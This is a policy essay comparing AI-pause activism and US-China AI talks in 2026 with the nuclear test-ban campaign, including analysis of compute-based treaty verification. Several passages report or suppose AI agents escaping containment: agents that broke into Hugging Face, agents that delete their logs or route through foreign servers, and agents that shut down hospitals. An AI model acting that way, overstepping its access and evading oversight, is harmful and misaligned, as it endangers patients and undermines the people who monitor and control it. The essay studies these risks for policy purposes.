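The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Among the winners, Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned in his victory speech that AI "risks human extinction" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

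In the short run, Congress is more likely to investigate AI companies than to pass a law. Pointer notes that before the election none of the AI bills in Congress, including the one from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, looked likely to advance soon. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide, because very different kinds of Democrat won. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the *Newsweek* webinar that some regions want the investment and that a national ban on data centres would be a mistake. Investigations don't need the president's signature, and they could force companies to hand over records that outsiders have not been able to get.

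### Beside the test-ban campaign

Women Strike for Peace claimed 50,000 participants in a single day, about 250 times the highest estimate for the San Francisco protest. Counting everyone who voted against a data centre would make the AI groups' numbers much larger, but most of those voters have never joined any group and were not asked about frontier AI. The test-ban campaign also had its greatest influence through foreign opinion, above all in Japan, India and Britain, whereas the AI campaign's victories so far are almost entirely American.

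Public pressure over AI is broader in other ways. Opposition to nuclear testing came mainly from people worried about war or their children's health. AI worries parents, junior programmers, union members and people who live next to a building site, and these groups don't divide clearly along party lines. Mamo heard young union members in Michigan ask whether the skills they were going into debt to learn would still be worth anything. He found voters less angry about any one use of AI than about a world that was "spinning faster" and out of their control.

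Expert support differs between the two campaigns. Linus Pauling collected 11,000 scientists' signatures for one simple request. The experts warning about AI include the heads of the companies with the most advanced systems, who are also seeking more money to develop them. Their warnings carry unusual authority because executives such as Dario Amodei understand the technology, but their position also makes people suspicious of the warnings.

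The test-ban campaigners had the advantage of a clear, shared demand. A British marcher who wanted unilateral disarmament and an American mother who wanted clean milk could both ask governments to stop exploding bombs, and everyone would know whether governments had stopped. People worried about AI variously want data centre limits, child protection, compensation for lost jobs, liability for accidents or a complete halt. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute even among safety advocates, in which one group wants to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and would see it as a defeat if the other group succeeded in keeping the most responsible developers in the lead.

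### Should AI safety try to become a mass movement?

For years the people most worried that AI could cause human extinction avoided public campaigning. They took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, and they got results. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain founded an institute to test models, and the European Union put safety testing into its AI Act. Donald Trump then cancelled the order, and the EU delayed parts of its law. Supporters of a mass movement say that gains won in private are easy to reverse because no voters will miss them.

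Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First thinks Congress will legislate on AI whatever happens, and that whoever organises voters will shape the result. He would build protests around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which he regards as symptoms of a few executives holding unaccountable power. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk, likewise says campaigners may need to take "side roads". A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic gives some support to this approach, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI.

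Anton Leicht, a policy writer, believes that campaigns on other AI issues won't lead to action on extinction risk. He thinks AI safety's main assets are its credibility with experts and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. He expects crowds to turn out for a data centre moratorium or a child safety bill, and legislators to drop extinction risk once they start bargaining. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, expects passionate people who misunderstand the problem to outnumber the specialists. He says the two groups can't even agree on the facts about data centres' water use.

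Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at Social Change Lab, thinks experts underrate the public. She points to Insulate Britain, a group that blocked motorways to demand better home insulation. Most people disliked the group, and by its own account it failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing enough attention to insulation that more moderate groups could win policy changes. Rogers thinks violence is different because it can discredit everyone.

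The fallout campaign partly supports both McCoy and Leicht. Concern about fallout in milk and baby teeth brought in people who would never have attended a meeting on deterrence, as McCoy would predict. Afterwards governments removed the fallout and kept the bombs, which is almost exactly what Leicht fears. But the specialists of the 1950s probably would not have got further without the public, since Eisenhower and Kennedy had excellent scientific advisers throughout and still could not get a comprehensive ban.

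The two approaches can coexist. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, admires the campaign against the slave trade, which combined work in Parliament with popular support. The campaign took 20 years to end the trade and about another 30 to end slavery itself, which is little comfort to someone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

### The case that a pause would be a mistake

Delay has victims too. Most Americans expect AI to contribute to medical and scientific breakthroughs, according to CBS News, and some people would die waiting for them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that faster progress would save a million lives a year, and that the catastrophe people fear would kill all eight billion people now alive. A one-year pause would then save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than:

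1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000

Put this way, the medical argument against a pause is weak for anyone who takes extinction seriously, because even a pause that reduced the risk slightly would be justified. But a pause might not reduce the risk at all. If the most careful developer stopped and a careless one carried on, the danger could rise while medical advances were also delayed. People who want responsible developers in the lead worry about this. Companies could also spend the pause buying chips and preparing larger training runs, as the Soviet Union prepared its tests during the moratorium, and progress would jump when the pause ended.

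David Sacks, a technology investor and ally of Trump, objects for a different reason. He worries that the leading AI companies will write the rules to suit themselves. His suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic sells frontier AI, calls for a slower pace and has given at least $20 million to a group that campaigns for regulation. A company near the front has less to fear from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. But Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, spent at least $54 million trying to prevent strict rules. People at the top of two leading companies thus paid for opposite sides, which would be odd if regulation were plainly good for such companies.

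The San Francisco protesters ask each company to stop only if the others do, which avoids some of these problems. No careless developer would carry on alone, and nobody would gain a lead. But a company could safely agree only if it could verify that the others, including those in China, had stopped.

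## Whether pressure could restrain both the United States and China

Like the companies, governments would find it hard to check that their rivals had stopped. American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI accidents, but neither government has offered to slow its own developers.

### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. As the visit ended, both governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government kept the term "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra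 and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks. Officials held the first session during a round of trade consultations that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Discussing AI alongside tariffs lets each side exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but it also means that a dispute over chips could delay talks about AI accidents.

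The incident channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

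Trump has said clearly that he does not want to slow AI development. The day after the announcement he said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though he said people had to be careful with it.

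Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise covers how capable an AI system may be, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation of how anyone would monitor the new one.

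The next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Public reports do not show whether the session took place or what came of it. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Beijing has welcomed the talks but not the idea of a slowdown. In its comparison with the Baruch Plan, Homeland Security News Wire described a Chinese suspicion that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a reporter asked a foreign ministry spokesman in September whether China was adopting the narrower American approach. The spokesman answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

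American policy that autumn gave China reasons for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rules broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But a week later it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium and other critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

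### How the AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one

In 1963 governments owned the bombs, the laboratories and the test sites, so Kennedy or Khrushchev could stop the work with an order. Companies now do most of the work on AI in both countries. An American president who wanted to halt it would probably need a new law, which the companies could challenge in court. The Chinese leadership can put pressure on a company without waiting for a new law, so a Chinese promise would be easier to carry out. It would also be harder to check, because Chinese companies face fewer reporters and lawsuits and have fewer employees willing to talk. Secrecy gave the Soviet Union much the same advantage in the arguments over inspection.

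Both sides think the United States is ahead, but the size of the lead depends on what one measures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he has a political interest in saying so. American officials could want to protect a seven-month lead, while Chinese officials could believe they can close it. A halt in AI development might preserve the American lead, as Bethe's panel expected a halt in nuclear testing to do in 1958, but only if China could not use the time to catch up on chips or methods.

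Pausing AI development would also cost more than the test ban did. Nuclear tests earned nothing, and a government that stopped them saved money. By 1963 each superpower could already destroy the other, so neither needed another test to be safe. No one can yet say how much AI would make a country secure. Frontier models bring in revenue, governments expect them to raise economic growth, and investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI development will continue. A pause would hurt both countries, though perhaps the United States more, because so much private money there depends on the next model. It could also hurt China by leaving it permanently in second place.

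Third parties mattered in 1963 mainly as an audience and as future nuclear powers. France and China could refuse to sign without stopping anyone else. In AI, some third countries control things that the United States and China need. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres it rents abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The countries that host those data centres could help to monitor their use.

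But these countries might not want to be neutral monitors. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman, when asked about the agreement, objected to "closed and exclusive" groups. China would see a monitoring system that relied on members of an American supply-chain group as part of the competition.

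### How public concern reaches decisions in China

American politicians at least have to explain themselves to people who want AI to slow down. Chinese leaders face no national election, and it is not clear that most Chinese people want a slowdown. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. But a gap of 44 points is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

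People who like AI products can still object to particular uses of them, and the Chinese government sometimes responds even when no one votes or marches. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, widely shared online, of food delivery riders whose apps set them such tight deadlines that they rode through red lights. The next year regulators told delivery companies to relax the deadlines, and national rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 included protections for workers.

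Air pollution is an even closer parallel to fallout. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly measurements of fine particles, which often showed that the air was much worse than officials described. Residents noticed the difference and complaints grew, and in 2012 the city began publishing its own figures. A national plan followed in 2013, and by 2021 average particle levels had fallen by about 40 per cent. The embassy's measurements helped to change policy in a one-party state because people could see the smog and the leadership worried about their anger. However, China could clean its air without conceding anything to the United States.

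Chinese AI regulation has the same limitation. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots and have their safety assessed before launch, and much of the testing concerns political content. The rules do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so they do not restrict frontier research. Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They could find common ground there, since both already care about products, but a rule on releases would still permit training.

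Chinese scientists may have more influence than the public on the larger danger. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, called for firm limits on AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A Chinese government-backed framework of September 2025 also lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. This is encouraging, but these scientists were not defying their government. They were in a similar position to the Soviet academicians who signed Pauling's petition while Moscow was calling for a test ban. Nobody knows how many would still call for limits if Beijing decided it had to race.

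### Semipalatinsk

The best evidence that people living under a communist government could stop a nuclear programme comes from Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union. The Soviet military had tested nuclear weapons near the city of Semipalatinsk since 1949. In February 1989, radioactive gas escaped from underground tests and drifted beyond the site. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov was due to read his work on live television, but instead he spoke about the leak and invited people to a meeting in the capital, Alma-Ata. Several thousand came, and they founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with Americans protesting against their own test site in Nevada.

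More than a million people signed the petition of the Nevada-Semipalatinsk anti-nuclear movement, and miners threatened to strike. The Soviet authorities cancelled more than half of the tests they had planned for 1989, and the last explosion at Semipalatinsk took place in October of that year. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site on 29 August 1991.

The movement achieved what American and British protesters never had, and it did so against underground tests. It had several advantages that were new in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship, so a speaker could accuse the military on a live broadcast. Suleimenov was a candidate in the first partly competitive Soviet elections in decades. Kazakh officials wanted more power for their republic, so they had their own reasons to side with the crowd against Moscow. The Cold War was easing, and Gorbachev had already paused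 testing for 18 months between 1985 and 1987, so missing another test did not look like surrender.

Even then, the military could test elsewhere, and it held the last Soviet test in the Arctic, a year after the last one at Semipalatinsk. Nazarbayev's decree came only days after a failed coup in Moscow had left the central government too weak to resist him.

China today has almost none of those conditions. Its government controls broadcasting and the internet closely, no province can defy Beijing as Kazakhstan defied Moscow, and competition with the United States is getting more intense. In the summer of 1989 the Chinese leadership sent troops against mass protests. Semipalatinsk shows what a public can do once a closed system has begun to open, so it gives little reason to expect a similar movement against a Chinese AI laboratory. Chinese residents might well stop a local data centre, but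 the developer could build it somewhere else, as the Soviet military moved its tests.

### What each side could see without inspectors

The 1963 negotiators got their treaty by banning only what countries could detect from outside one another's borders. An AI agreement based on the same principle would have to start with things that are large, leave the country or become public.

Large data centres are the easiest to find. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can estimate how much electricity a site uses. Outsiders can also track many of the chips because few factories make them, though smuggling and China's growing domestic production make that harder. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it. Runaway agents are perhaps the closest counterpart to radioactive debris, because they cross borders and leave traces on other people's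 computers, as the intrusions of 2026 did. Unlike debris, however, an agent can work through a server in a third country or delete its logs.

Other signs of AI development are not visible from outside. Satellite images cannot show whether a building is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. They also cannot show whether a developer has found a better algorithm. Small training runs fit into ordinary buildings, and even a large run might be spread over several sites.

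How small a run someone could hide depends on where the limit is. Researchers measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Suppose that one H100, an Nvidia chip, performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, or about half its maximum rate at low precision. A thousand chips would then reach the ban in:

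10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

The table applies the same calculation to other cases. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The last column shows a limit a thousand times higher.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
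| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

A thousand chips use about as much electricity as 1,200 American homes, which a factory or a large office complex could easily hide, so remote detection could not enforce the draft's limit. It might enforce a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP, because a developer would need a very large site for months, or many smaller ones working together, to exceed it. That limit is probably nearer the scale of today's biggest runs. But newer chips do more work with less power, so even that limit would become harder to monitor each year.

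A partial agreement that needed no inspectors might therefore cap the size of new data centres, require each side to declare its largest ones, and make each government responsible for AI agents that escape from its territory. The cap could slow the biggest training runs. None of these rules would stop a company from finding a better algorithm or running many experiments below the cap. The rule on escaped agents would give developers a strong reason to improve containment, with much the same result as OpenAI's September pause.

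### A stricter agreement, and what it would take to check it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, have drafted an agreement that relies on tracking and inspecting AI chips rather than on remote detection. The United States and China would lead a coalition with a joint council. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant controls into them.

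The 16-chip rule fits the training limits quite well. As the table shows, a group that small would take two years to reach the banned training size. It could pass the monitoring threshold in a week, but a run of that size is much less dangerous.

The draft's checks would be far more intrusive than anything the superpowers considered in 1963. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of two or three inspections a year, whereas the draft would put foreign inspectors permanently inside the most valuable buildings in both countries. The draft's supporters admit that this could expose sensitive information. Chinese officials would worry about espionage, as Soviet officials did, and American companies would worry about their trade secrets.

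Better algorithms are the hardest problem for the proposed limit on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, roughly what some researchers have estimated, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. A fixed limit would slow progress but not stop it, so the draft also bans some research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. That might work in a country where researchers can speak to reporters, but a Chinese or American researcher on a secret military project seems very unlikely to volunteer the truth to a foreign interviewer.

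Supporters of such an agreement accept that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. They believe a committed coalition of the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country, through sanctions if necessary. That is plausible for chips, because so few companies matter there, but less so for algorithms, which a small group anywhere could develop.

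### How a limit would end

A government will hesitate to sign an agreement if it cannot tell how it might get out. Finke looked at eight sets of agreements, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered a country that wanted to leave early.

That gap matters more for AI, because people expect large benefits from developing it safely. Finke considers a fixed end date, which is simple to check but gives companies a deadline to prepare for. Finke also considers a council of experts that would decide when AI had become safe, but governments might disagree with the council, or with each other about which danger they had signed the agreement to prevent. Finke recommends a compromise, with limits that last for a fixed period while a new organisation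 works out the conditions for relaxing them.

Countries could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave the agreement just as the outsider was ready to start training.

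This leaves no margin for late detection. If members took six weeks to notice the construction site, the outsider would have six weeks of training before members could lawfully respond. The 1963 treaty required three months' notice, but a country that lost three months of testing still had its arsenal. A shorter notice period would let members respond to outsiders sooner, but it would give them less protection from a member that prepared in secret and then left.

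Finke's analysis also assumes that governments would see the danger from AI as comparable to the danger of nuclear war in the 1960s. This assumption is reasonable for asking what a willing government would sign. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Neither Trump nor Xi has said anything in public that suggests a similar fear of AI.

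### The fear of handing over the lead

In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress can only bind people under American law, so a Chinese developer could continue, and Scher and colleagues estimate that it would catch up in about six months. The objection is that if the most cautious country stops first, the least scrupulous one will end up with the most powerful systems. Bessent makes a version of this argument when he calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

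The objection to a one-sided pause is strong, and the draft's supporters accept it. They argue that it is a reason for a joint agreement instead, and that if nobody can control superintelligence, having the more responsible country build it does not help.

Each side can also raise this objection about the other. American officials point to Chinese censorship and cyberattacks. Chinese officials can point out that American agents broke into Hugging Face and that an American president has promised not to slow down. If each government thinks it is the scrupulous one, both can conclude from the argument that they should continue.

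McNamara told critics of the test ban to compare its risks with the risks of having no treaty. That argument applies to AI too, up to a point. Without an agreement, China is free to train anything it can afford, so an agreement would be a mistake only if cheating under it were much more dangerous than open competition. With AI, cheating might be that dangerous. A single secret nuclear test seldom produced a new weapon, and no new weapon would have let either superpower escape retaliation. But if the more dramatic forecasts are right, a secret training run could give its owner an advantage that nobody could punish afterwards, and even a small chance of success might then tempt a government to cheat.

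Whether governments would cheat on an agreement depends mostly on whether their leaders think superintelligence can be controlled. Leaders who think it would be a very powerful weapon will cheat or expect others to. Those who think it would escape its makers would expect to gain nothing by building it, so they have a reason to keep the agreement even when nobody is checking. Protests over electricity bills are unlikely to change these beliefs, and public pressure matters here mainly if it does.

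Even a government that cares only about its lead might be able to accept a short pause. Three months would use up almost half of a seven-month lead, and 25 days, the longest that OpenAI could have lost in August and September, about an eighth. Such a government could pause long enough to repair a dangerous system, but not long enough for researchers to solve the problem of controlling AI in general.

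### If the harm happens in one country

If escaped agents belonging to an American company shut down American hospitals and patients died, the company would probably stop the training on its own within days, as OpenAI did. Public anger would give Congress a reason to act quickly, and politicians would risk little by supporting regulation, since most voters already favour it. If Congress passed a bill, Trump would have to decide whether to veto it despite the deaths that prompted it.

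Washington would tell Beijing what had happened through the new channel, and Chinese officials would probably order checks on their own laboratories. Xi would have no obvious reason to stop training. His government could blame the deaths on American recklessness and use the American pause to catch up. After two or three months, American companies and generals would be warning that China was doing so. The likely results are a reporting law, stricter containment and liability for developers, and frontier training would probably resume within the year.

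If a Chinese company's agents did the same in China, the public reaction would come later. Censors might remove the first reports, and officials would punish the company and inspect the others. American hawks would cite the accident as proof that China cannot be trusted with advanced AI and call for tighter chip controls. Pressure on one government would again become an argument for the other to go faster.

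The most dangerous case would be American AI agents shutting down a Chinese hospital, because Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution lists a hospital shutdown among the incidents the channel should cover, but a government can only report what it knows. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had begun breaking into Hugging Face. During that time, Washington could truthfully have told Beijing that it knew of no American involvement, and Beijing would have found the later correction hard to believe.

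### If the harm happens in both

If hospitals in both countries failed within the same two weeks because developers in each had trained agents in a similar way, each government would have its own victims, records and investigators. Neither would need to trust the other's account of what went wrong, and neither could present the accident as a foreign failure for long. Pressure would come through Congress and the press in America, and through bereaved families, doctors and worried local officials in China. China's leadership might move faster than Congress, as it has when other dangers reached people's homes.

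The two leaders already meet often, so they could quickly agree to pause the kind of training that had caused the deaths while investigators compared results. That first pause might need little verification, because both governments would fear their own systems and restarting early would mainly endanger the country that did it.

Once the fear faded, the two countries would have to decide what to do next. If the investigators blamed poor security, both countries could adopt containment rules and resume training. A ceiling on training would make sense to both only if the investigators concluded that nobody could yet control systems of that size. The negotiators would then face all the problems that made the draft agreement difficult, including hidden chips and military exemptions, and would probably settle for a limit on the largest data centres, which each side could check for itself.

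This is the more hopeful scenario, but it still requires the accident to be severe enough to frighten both leaderships, mild enough that they can still negotiate, and similar enough in both countries that they draw the same conclusion. The missile crisis frightened both superpowers in October 1962, but they took nine more months to agree on a treaty, even though Western governments had been offering an atmospheric ban for years. In late 2026, the United States and China have no comparable offer on AI, only a plan to compare how they test models before release.
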